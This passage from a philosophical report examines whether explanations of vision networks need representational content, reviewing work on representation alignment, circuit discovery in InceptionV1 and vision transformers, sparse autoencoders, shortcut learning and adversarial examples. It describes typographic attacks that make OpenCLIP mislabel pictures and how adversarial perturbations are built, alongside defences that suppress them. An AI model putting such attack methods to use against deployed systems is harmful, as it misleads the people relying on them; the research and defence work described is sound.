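Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Some measures rise with the number of units in a layer even when the two models' activations are independent. Depth also raises scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 40-layer models have 1,600.

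Their correction shuffles the pairing of pictures and captions many times and recalculates the score each time, including the search for the best layers. This shows what scores chance produces. If τ is the threshold that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max[(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), 0].

An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 and a maximum of 1 becomes 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

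Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between alignment and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbourhood measure that Huh and colleagues had mainly used. The correction therefore removed much of the evidence that models converge on the same overall structure, but little of the evidence about neighbourhoods. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis instead, that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

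The evidence from nearest neighbours also depends on the size of the collection, as Koepke and colleagues showed. Among 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because the collection has nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make and model. The alignment score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model have similar broad categories but arrange the details differently.

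Researchers still disagree about the trend. Koepke and colleagues measured ability with reasoning tests and found that the trend levelled off for recent language models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that it continues if the captions are clean and informative enough, but that alignment remains well below that between models of the same kind. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that shared neighbours are evidence of one of the weakest kinds of agreement, while the original hypothesis requires one of the strongest.

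On the other side, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained on different kinds of data can learn the same vectors up to a rotation, provided that the data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. It also reports that a text model with 109 million weights aligned with vision better than language models 660 times larger. Low alignment may therefore partly reflect how language models are trained, and future models could match much more closely.

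### Why alignment does not fix content

Landau and Keren argue that even strong alignment wouldn't show what the models represent. Alignment compares how two systems organise their inputs, but doesn't determine what their states are about or when those states are wrong. The evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Landau and Keren take the recalibration as further support because they think it suggests that larger models have more accidental correlations between activations and properties of the world. That reading goes beyond the result, since Gröger and colleagues measured accidental similarity only between models. But the argument about content would apply even if chance affected none of the scores, so it doesn't depend on this reading.

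Two copies of the wolf classifier illustrate this. They have the same weights, so they align perfectly by any measure, and both label the husky on snow "wolf". If the unit represents snow in one copy, it presumably represents snow in the other, and the same holds if it represents "wolf". Comparing the copies therefore gives no reason to prefer one interpretation of the unit over the other.

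## What tracing and altering a model's circuits shows

Probes and similarity scores show which activations correlate with which images, but not how the activations produce a label. To find that out, researchers trace the connections inside a network, alter some of them and observe how the output changes. This gives them a causal account of the network's parts, but it is an open question whether that account has to mention what any part represents.

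### Mechanistic explanation

Many philosophers of science hold that we explain why something happens by describing the mechanism behind it. Rabiza collects the main definitions of a mechanism in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. For Stuart Glennan, a mechanism is a complex system whose parts produce a behaviour by interacting according to causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver describe it as entities, such as the chambers and valves of a heart, that engage in activities, such as contracting and closing. How the entities are organised also matters, because the same valves in another order would not pump blood.

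Scientists usually discover a mechanism by dividing a behaviour into simpler tasks (decomposition) and finding the part that performs each one (localisation). Sometimes they also build a model from the parts they have identified and check whether it behaves like the original (recomposition). In an image classifier, Rabiza counts units, filters and circuits as entities, and convolution, rectification and pooling as activities.

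None of these definitions mentions content. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) think researchers should study large networks the way biologists study organisms, but doubt the resulting explanation has to use concepts. But a mechanism is always a mechanism for some behaviour, and researchers have to describe that behaviour before they can look for the mechanism.

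### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in one of the network's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves. Each has a part that needs only activations and weights, and all but one also have a part that needs a label.

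| Evidence | What needs only activations and weights | What needs a label |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures optimised to activate the unit | Adjusting pixels to raise the activation | Recognising the result as a curve |
| Photographs that activate it most | Ranking photographs by activation | Judging what the top ones share |
| Drawn curves, lines and corners | Recording the activations | Choosing which shapes to draw |
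| Rotated photographs | Observing that one unit's activation falls as its neighbour's rises | Nothing |
| Weights from earlier units | Multiplying and adding | Reading the earlier units as line and curve detectors |
| Weights to later units | Following the weights forward | Reading the later units as circle and spiral detectors |
| A copy with hand-set weights | Comparing the copy's activations with the original's | Deciding which weights to set |

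Most of these labels describe pictures. One can define a curve by its radius and orientation, and saying that such shapes raise a unit's activation is a causal claim. Someone who avoids representational vocabulary could therefore accept everything in the right-hand column.

A closer study of a single unit is harder to describe in purely causal terms. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues tested unit 3b:379. Without looking at the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But the unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak activations came from patches that Cammarata had not labelled as curves.

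To measure how much the weak activations matter, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, if 90 patches produce an activation of 1 and 10 patches produce an activation of 40, the weak activations contribute 90 to the total and the strong ones 400. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

*Curve Detectors* attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire. Some labels were indeed wrong, since a closer look at what had activated the unit revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But "misfire" is a content-based description, and a causal account would list the noisy images as further causes of the unit's activity. This is the disjunction problem again, in a real network. The paper defends the simple description on the grounds that weak responses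 to edges and angles are a natural by-product of how the network computes curves. That is a reason to treat curves as the main cause, but it doesn't establish that the other responses are mistakes.

The curve circuit involves about 50,000 weights across five layers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out its algorithm, in which simple edge filters combine into lines and small curves, which combine into larger curves. They then built an artificial version by setting every weight by hand. When they showed both versions drawings of curves with many radii and orientations, the artificial units responded much as the originals did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. It is hard to see how anyone could have chosen those weights without thinking about curves, so the copy's success shows that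 the researchers needed the idea of a curve to find the algorithm. It does not show that the algorithm itself includes that idea, because the copy, like the original, consists only of weights.

### From windows and wheels to a car

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cars. Its main inputs come from earlier units that Olah and colleagues label as detectors for windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights, so a part's position affects the car unit's activation. Windows raise it when they are near the top of the unit's field, and wheels raise it when they are near the bottom.

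A simplified version of the circuit has only a top and a bottom position and leaves out the car body. Suppose the weights from the window unit are +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and those from the wheel unit are the reverse. For a car with a window activation of 3 at the top and a wheel activation of 2 at the bottom, the weighted sum is 3 + 2 = 5. If the same car is upside down, the sum is −5, which the rectifier turns into 0.

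The arithmetic stays the same if we call the two earlier units A and B. The car unit's activation is high when A is active near the top and B near the bottom. The labels connect this arithmetic to pictures, so a reader who knows that A responds to windows and B to wheels can predict the result for an upside-down car without running the network. The causal summary "responds to windows" is enough for this prediction, without the further claim that A represents windows.

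Olah and colleagues propose editing weights to test whether someone understands a circuit. If we set the wheel unit's bottom weight to 0, the sum for the upright car falls from 5 to 3, which we can calculate without labels. But we need the labels to predict that the edited unit will be worse at separating cars from other things with windows at the top, such as buildings.

The labels are also useful when one unit responds to several unrelated things. If two connected units each respond to five such things, the single weight between them is part of 25 different connections, which researchers have to separate to follow the circuit. Olah and colleagues found that in the layer after the car unit, the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units because cars and dogs rarely appear together. The label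 "car" therefore refers to one unit in one layer and a pattern across several units in the next. Someone using only weights could also connect the two by tracing where the first unit sends its output.

### How Vi-CD finds a circuit

Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual units. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the search for circuits in vision transformers with a method called Vi-CD, which treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output enters the second's input through the residual stream. Because each component adds its output to that stream, an experimenter can change what one component passes to another and leave its other connections alone.

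The number of possible edges grows with the square of both the number of layers and the number of heads per layer. Żukowska and colleagues reduce it by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node while keeping their outputs separate.

Next, the researchers prepared pairs of pictures, starting with 128 photographs per class that the model classified correctly. In a copy of each photograph, one program located the object and another replaced it with plausible background. They call the original, x, the clean input and the copy, x̃, the corrupted input. In a pair for the class "zebra", the two pictures differ only where the zebra was.

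They then apply activation patching. The program runs the model on both pictures and stores what every node contributes. To test a candidate circuit, it gives each node v the input

in(v) = Σ [ i(u, v) × r(u, x) + (1 − i(u, v)) × r(u, x̃) ],

where the sum runs over all the nodes u that feed into v, and r(u, x) is what u contributes when the model processes x. The indicator i(u, v) is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges in the circuit therefore carry activations from the picture with the zebra, and all other edges carry activations from the picture without it.

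In the two-unit network from the beginning of the report, the zebra picture produced activations of 24 and 4, which gave scores of 3.2 for "zebra" and 2.2 for "horse". Suppose that painting out the zebra changes the activations to 0 and 3. If we patch only the second unit, the zebra score is 0.1 × 24 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.0, a drop of 0.2. If we patch only the first, it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, a drop of 2.4, and "horse" has the higher score, 1.0.

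Vi-CD goes through the edges one at a time and permanently removes each edge whose loss changes the target label's score by less than a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the edge from the first unit would stay and the edge from the second would go. What remains is the circuit, E_C. It counts as faithful if

M(E) − M(E_C) ≤ ε,

where M(E) is the full model's performance, M(E_C) is the circuit's, and ε is the largest loss the researchers will accept. They use accuracy for M, so that the final test differs from the score they used to select the edges. They set the thresholds to keep more than 80% of the original performance.

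The result depends on what the program paints out. In the wolf classifier, the snow unit has an activation of 1 for a wolf on snow, and it stays at 1 if the program paints out the wolf, because the snow is still there. Vi-CD would then remove the unit's edge, since patching it changes nothing. A circuit with no edges would label all 95 correctly classified wolves as "wolf", so it would be perfectly faithful even though it left out the only thing the network responds to. If the program painted out the snow instead, Vi-CD would keep the edge.

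Żukowska and colleagues see it as an advantage that their method ignores the background, since they want circuits for objects. A Vi-CD circuit therefore explains the difference the object makes, which may not be everything that led to the label.

### Circuits in ViT-B and OpenCLIP

Żukowska and colleagues applied Vi-CD to ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, and to OpenCLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. On ViT-B, the circuits classified pictures of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges. The best rival method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of testing it, needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The comparison was similar on OpenCLIP. Circuits made of random edges classified poorly, so in these models, unlike in the wolf classifier, the background alone was not enough.

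They compared circuits using intersection over union, counting shared edges instead of shared pixels. The circuits for two breeds of corgi were much more alike than those for a corgi and a revolver, and the revolver's circuit was closest to those for rifles. They also searched for the circuit of the same class 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 pictures. The overlap between the results was usually between 0.6 and 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 75 to 89 edges.

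Żukowska and colleagues take this variation as evidence that the model has several partly overlapping ways to recognise the same class. The search may cause some of the variation, because a small difference in an early choice can affect many later ones. The overlap also grew as they used more pictures. Either way, "the zebra circuit" refers to a family of subgraphs.

### The circuits behind typographic attacks

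A typographic attack adds written words to a picture so that the model gives the wrong label. Writing "orange" across photographs in large letters made OpenCLIP label 56.5% of them as oranges, and "zebra" worked on 22.7%. Some words, such as "projectile", had no effect.

To find the circuits responsible, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the roles of the pictures. The photograph with writing on it became the clean input, and the ordinary photograph became the corrupted one. They did this for 13 words that worked well as attacks. For each component in a circuit they then averaged the difference between its activations with and without the writing, which gave a direction v. To suppress the attack, they changed the component's output h to

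h − α × max(0, c) × v, with c = (h · v) / |v|²,

where α sets the strength. If h is (3, 1) and v is (1, 0), then c is 3, and a strength of 1 turns h into (0, 1). The part of the output that lies along the direction of the writing is gone, and the rest is unchanged.

Before this change, the attacks succeeded on about 39% of pictures. Afterwards they succeeded on 2.8% for large text, 1.6% for many small words and 3.1% for words around the border. These rates are low partly because the researchers chose to report the strength of the change at which the success rate had fallen by 90%. The effect on accuracy for pictures without writing is more informative. Accuracy fell only from about 57% to 56% for large and small text, but to 50% for text around the border. When the researchers altered the same number of random edges, accuracy fell about as much, but the attacks were much less affected. Altering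 edges outside the circuit sometimes even made the attacks more successful.

In another experiment, Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for a purpose they had not been selected for. In the RoCOCO benchmark, a model must find the right caption for a picture when some captions contain added words about danger, such as the names of weapons. The researchers suppressed the directions corresponding to the OpenCLIP circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles while the model processed harmless pictures. The share of cases in which it chose a manipulated caption fell from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%. Suppressing random edges instead reduced it to about 9%, so much, but not all, of the improvement was specific to the weapon circuits.

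### Circuits that change with the pictures

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a search can return a different circuit when researchers replace a few pictures of a crocodile with others. The circuit may then reflect incidental features of the chosen pictures, such as a bird that often stands near the crocodile.

Their remedy is to run the search many times on random parts of the collection. In the main experiments on images, they dropped each picture with a probability of 0.6, repeated the search 1,000 times, and kept a channel only if they could be confident that it would appear in more than 95% of such searches. They proved that the decisions made this way stay the same after up to

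r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

changes to the collection, where τ is the required share of searches, p is the probability of dropping a picture, and the brackets mean rounding down. With these settings, log 0.55 / log 0.6 is about 1.17, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one picture. That is a modest guarantee, although larger collections allow stronger ones.

For "digital watch", the stable channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the unstable ones, which failed the test, responded to hands and wrists. Without the unstable channels, the circuit was 34% smaller and its accuracy was 26% higher. Across 100 ImageNet classes in the ResNet-101 network, the stable circuits reached 95% accuracy with about a third of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels.

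The accuracy figures need some care because Anani and colleagues test each circuit only on pictures of its own class. A crocodile circuit that produced "crocodile" for every picture would therefore score 100%. This may partly explain why their circuits reached 94% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs on which the full network scored 7%. The evidence about stability doesn't have this weakness. When they repeated the search for circuits on unusual pictures of the same classes, the stable circuits generally changed less than the ordinary ones.

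The program removed the wrist channels only by counting how often each channel appeared. It had no information about wrists, though a defender of content could say that the procedure separates the parts that represent watches from those that merely respond to things near watches. People supplied the concept of a watch once, when they put the pictures into a folder called "digital watch", and learned what the channels respond to when they looked at the results.

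### Sparse features and their labels

Researchers now commonly use sparse autoencoders to look for representational vehicles in vision models, and they usually label the components by the pictures that activate them most. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Activation to Intervention* that two components can be active on almost the same parts of the same pictures and still differ. For example, one may correlate with the presence of a pattern on a bird's feathers and the other with the pattern's density.

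They separate such cases by changing a component and turning the result back into a picture. If h is the vector for an image patch, z is the component's activation and w is its direction, the altered vector is

h′ = h + (γ − 1) × z × w.

A γ of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 removes it, and 2 doubles it. A separate decoder then generates an image from the altered vectors so that people can see what changed.

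Gu and colleagues measured how well different kinds of evidence explain a component by giving the evidence to GPT-5.6-Terra, a language model that accepts images, and having it predict which of two new pictures would activate the component more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy in percent for components of the vision model DINOv3, on a collection of bird photographs and on ImageNet.

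| Evidence about the component | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A description in words | 62.8 | 74.1 |
| Pictures with high activation | 66.3 | 74.7 |
| High-activation pictures and altered pictures | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| Pictures with high and with low activation | 73.0 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8 | 76.2 |

The altered pictures helped with birds but not with ImageNet for this model. The first row bears more directly on representational vocabulary. The descriptions were the sort of content that researchers attribute to components, and the language model wrote them from the high-activation pictures, yet it still predicted better from the pictures than from the descriptions. So the descriptions carry information about what a component will do, but they leave out some of the information in the pictures, especially where the differences between pictures are subtle.

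Other studies give further reasons for caution. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also scored labels by how well a language model could use them to predict activations. These scores were unrelated to the usual measures of a good autoencoder, such as sparsity, and those measures were unrelated to one another. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with ones with random weights. In two of the four layers it examined, some trained components had clearer meanings, but in the other two many were ambiguous, so trained and random components did not always differ sharply. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that blurring the image regions highlighted by selected components weakened an aircraft classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, but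 single components were often not decisive causes.

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced whole circuits of labelled components to learn how models such as OpenCLIP connect an icon of a flaming face with an abstract word such as "angry". They found paths that begin with colours and simple shapes, often pass through components for things like fire or faces, and end at the abstract word. When they added strong noise to the components that carried half of the influence on the answer, the probability of the correct word fell about sevenfold. Noise in randomly chosen components had very little effect.

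This intervention tests the paths more than the labels, because Ding and colleagues chose the components by the strength of their influence. A check by human annotators is better evidence for the labels. The annotators found a specific relation between the labelled component and the abstract word, such as fire standing for anger, in 74.6% of the links they agreed on. When the researchers paired components with the wrong words, the figure was 22.9%.

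The labels also can't misrepresent what is in an icon, which content should be able to do. Ding and colleagues gave a component a label only if the thing it names was present in the icon being processed. For example, a component that is usually active for circles and for red things counts as "red" when the icon contains no circle. This rule makes the circuits easier to read, but it also means that no component can represent something that isn't there.

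### Does content do more than choose the target?

Vi-CD returns a graph that lists edges between heads and MLPs and contains no reference to zebras, but the researchers obtained it by removing zebras from photographs. We can interpret the role of content here in two ways.

On the target reading, content only identifies what the researchers want to explain. If they gave the program two folders of picture files without saying how the folders differ, it would return the same graph. Reversing the roles of the pictures in the typographic experiments fits this reading well, because which picture counts as "clean" depends on the researchers' question. Somebody did have to make the folders, and the 128 pairs have little in common in their pixels except that a zebra is missing from one picture in each. That is a fact about photographs and how people classify animals, and it doesn't follow that any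 state inside the model is about zebras, as one would expect from Egan's separation of the task from the mechanism.

On the grouping reading, content also sorts the states inside the model. It explains why different states belong together and predicts what will happen when someone alters them in a new way. But although the varying circuits for the zebra class are all for zebras, their shared effect on the zebra score is enough to group them. Similarly, the weights connecting the single car unit to the scattered pattern explain how the car signal moves from one to the other.

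The weapon circuits are stronger evidence. Żukowska and colleagues found them with pictures of weapons and then used them to change how the model matched harmless pictures with captions. Thinking of the circuits as being about weapons gives a reason to try this, while the lists of edges alone give no particular reason to. However, a measurement without labels, such as the angle between the directions in the circuits and the vectors for the added words, might have predicted the result equally well.

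Comparing pictures with written words could help decide between the two readings. Żukowska and colleagues used "zebra" and "church" both as classes of picture and as attack words, so an experimenter can find one circuit in OpenCLIP for photographed zebras and another for the written word. The experimenter would first predict how far suppressing the direction for the written word "zebra" will lower the scores for photographed zebras and for photographed churches. These predictions would use only measurements that need no labels, such as the edges the circuits share, the angle between their directions and the gradients of the scores. A second set of predictions would also use whether the word and the photograph have the same label. The experimenter would then suppress the direction and compare both sets with the measured drops. The grouping reading gains support if the labels improve the predictions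 for new words; otherwise, the target reading is enough.

Even a clear success for the labels would not settle whether explanations need content, because "both circuits respond to things connected with zebras" groups the circuits just as well as "both represent zebras" without implying that either could be wrong. To show that correctness matters, a realist would need a prediction that depends on it. Unit 3b:379 could be used to test this, following Geiger and colleagues' suggestion that a system may treat some of its own states as errors. An experimenter could choose patches with faint curves and patches of noise that activate the unit equally, then check whether later layers give less weight to the response to noise. If they do, calling that response a misfire would have predicted something about the rest of the network. A causal account could also include this difference in weight, but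 perhaps only after somebody had measured it.

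## Explanations from training data and architecture that mention no content

Finding a circuit means examining and altering a network's internal parts. We could instead explain the labels a network assigns by its architecture and training images. If that worked for every question about classification, nobody would have to decide what any internal state represents.

### The recipe as the explanation

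In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand this code, but training produces millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who understands how these enable the network to distinguish cats from dogs. They propose explaining the network instead by its architecture, objective (the loss that training reduces), learning rule and data.

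The first three ingredients fit into a few equations, but the data don't, and Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone could shorten them much. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any rule. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and clowns often hold them. At the time of their paper, researchers could not easily shrink networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 weights, and people could not understand the smaller networks either.

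So the recipe is short only because it refers to the data without describing them. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) asks whether an account of how vision works would have to include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording allow that something better may be found, an intermediate language in which engineers could write a good classifier without training it. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues achieved a small part of this by rebuilding InceptionV1's curve circuit with weights they set by hand.

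This argument concerns the length of explanations and doesn't bear on whether a network's states have content. Lillicrap and Kording freely refer to a network's representations. But the argument does weaken the case that researchers need representational vocabulary in practice, because an engineer can change how a network behaves by changing the data, the loss or the architecture, without interpreting any units.

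A training recipe can also explain a network's internal organisation. Freeborn (2026) argues in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* that training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and that there is little pressure to unify them once predictions are good enough. Unified solutions typically appear only when training strongly favours simple solutions and there is a regularity to find. If this holds for images, it may help explain why Żukowska and colleagues kept finding different, partly overlapping circuits for one class. It would also be a problem for realists, because a patchwork may contain no single state that stands for zebras.

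### Which differences between pictures matter

Räz (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, draws on a model of explanation that the philosopher Wesley Salmon set out in 1971. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

*Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) gives a simple case in which photographers show dogs outdoors more often than cats, so the background is relevant to the label. Suppose a collection has 100 dogs and 100 cats, with 80 of the dogs and 20 of the cats outdoors. The probability of "dog" is 0.5 for a random picture, 0.8 for an outdoor one and 0.2 for an indoor one. If the probability for outdoor pictures is 0.8 in both sun and rain, the weather is irrelevant. When no further division would change the probabilities, the partition of the pictures is homogeneous. On Salmon's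 model, we then explain a picture's label by giving the probabilities and stating the picture's group.

Räz proves that homogeneous partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything the picture reveals about the label, and a minimal one keeps nothing else. In the example, the summary is a single bit, outdoors or indoors. The link to networks comes from the information bottleneck, a theory on which training implicitly looks for a summary T of the picture X that minimises

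I(X; T) − β × I(T; Y),

where Y is the label and I is mutual information. The first term penalises keeping details of the picture, the second rewards keeping information about the label, and β sets the balance. The link to networks is less secure than the proof, since Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed in 2018 that trained networks generally compress their inputs in this way.

The summary groups pictures only by their label probabilities, so this explanation doesn't depend on what any state of the network is about, and the groups don't need names. If a tennis ball and a wet pavement each raised the probability of "dog" to 0.9, pictures of either would belong to the same group. Räz calls this kind of explanation "subcausal". The background could be relevant to the labels in a collection even if a particular network ignored it and relied on ears.

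### A measured shortcut

Researchers made the Waterbirds dataset to test whether networks rely on the background. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto scenes of water and land, and put nearly all the waterbirds in the training set on water. When Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained network in 2020, it labelled about 97% of pictures correctly on the training set's mix of backgrounds, but it was right on only 60% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This is shortcut learning, or relying on a correlation that holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, as the wolf classifier did with snow.

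Changing the training method can reduce reliance on misleading cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared ordinary training with training that also uses language. The tests covered Waterbirds, faces with hair colour as a misleading cue, and small pictures tinted a different colour for each class. The ordinary networks often relied on hair colour or background. Language guidance raised performance, particularly on the birds and faces, and maps of the regions that influenced the networks shifted towards the birds and facial features.

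The paper suggests that language acts as a "conceptual filter". Its result supports the weaker claim that changing the training objective changed which correlations were useful.

### Patterns that people do not notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for predictive patterns that, unlike hair colour and water, people don't notice and have no names for. They started from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network mislabels them. Earlier researchers had tended to treat these as flukes of the training sample or of high-dimensional geometry.

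Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each picture. Suppose one feature averages 0.8 and an attacker can lower that by 0.3, while another averages 0.4 and an attacker can lower that by 0.6. Under attack, the first still averages 0.5, but the second averages −0.2 and so tends to indicate the wrong class. The second feature is therefore useful but non-robust. Ordinary training can still produce a model that relies on it, because it improves accuracy on unaltered pictures.

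To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take an ordinary picture, such as a dog, and choose another class as the target, such as "cat".
2. Adjust the pixels, within a small limit, until a standard network labels the picture "cat".
3. Add the altered picture to the new training set with the label "cat".

A person looking through the set sees dogs labelled as cats, ships labelled as frogs and so on. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these pictures alone, then tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on a restricted version of ImageNet.

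| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, target chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, target fixed by the original class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row, with fixed targets, is the stricter test. With random targets, the alterations might add a faint visible trace, such as a cat's outline, and the network could learn from that. With fixed targets, every dog might be labeled "cat", so the network learns the wrong answer from anything visibly doglike. It still did far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

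Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use any signal that predicts the label, and that ears or a tail are no more natural to a classifier than an equally predictive pattern that people can't see. They add that as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. If so, descriptions in terms of fur and ears leave out part of what determines the label. The experiment shows that the patterns are enough to train a new network, but it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on them when fur and ears are also available.

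### What later experiments confirmed and limited

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. They also confirmed an exception that Preetum Nakkiran had found in 2019. They altered pictures to fool one network but not others that differed from it only in their random starting weights. Networks trained on these pictures scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing.

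Crawford and colleagues call such pictures adversarial bugs, because they exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, the attacked network returned to the original label for about 86% of the bugs, but kept the false label for about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples. Bugs are common only among weak attacks. When an attacker could change each pixel value by at most 3 on a scale of 255, roughly 40% of the successful attacks hardly affected the other networks. With a limit of 8, only 0.2% did.

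Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the patterns are useful for anything except learning labels. They trained networks on pictures that contained only non-robust features, using three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They measured how well a linear probe classified natural pictures from each network's activations. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy with the worst method was 0.307 of its accuracy after training on natural pictures, compared with 0.791 for robust features. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.134 and 0.672. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

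That conclusion may be too strong, because a network trained to fill in hidden patches gains little from a faint pattern, even one that predicts the class well. But the result counts against the idea that non-robust features are as generally informative as shapes and colours.

Two other papers trace the vulnerability to different sources. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points to superposition, in which a network spreads several features over the same units, as InceptionV1 does with cars and dogs. Features that share units interfere with one another, and an attacker can add up many small interferences. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness and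 vice versa. In a real network, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they had no way to control superposition directly.

### Content without a name

A realist can accept all of these results, because none of the theories of content described earlier requires people to have a word for what a state represents. If a unit responds to a faint pattern that is common in pictures of frogs, it may represent the pattern or the frogs, just as the wolf classifier's unit may represent snow or wolves.

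However, content-based descriptions lose their main convenience when the content has no name. "This unit represents fur" is useful because readers already know a great deal about fur. From "This unit represents pattern 4,071", readers learn only that the activation rises with some function of the pixels, which they could also learn from a causal description.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks whether the patterns belong to the things in the pictures. To the usual categories of signal and noise, Buckner adds artefacts, which are useful for prediction but come partly from the processing. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, reliably indicates where the light was, but there was no flare in the scene. Similarly, on one cycling route in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave Buckner the jagged visual disturbance of a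 migraine. The disturbance was a perfect sign of that forest on a sunny day, though nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

Buckner doesn't conclude that non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see striking contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. A network might likewise detect real features that people miss. Whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Lens flares are usually unwanted, for example, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with them.

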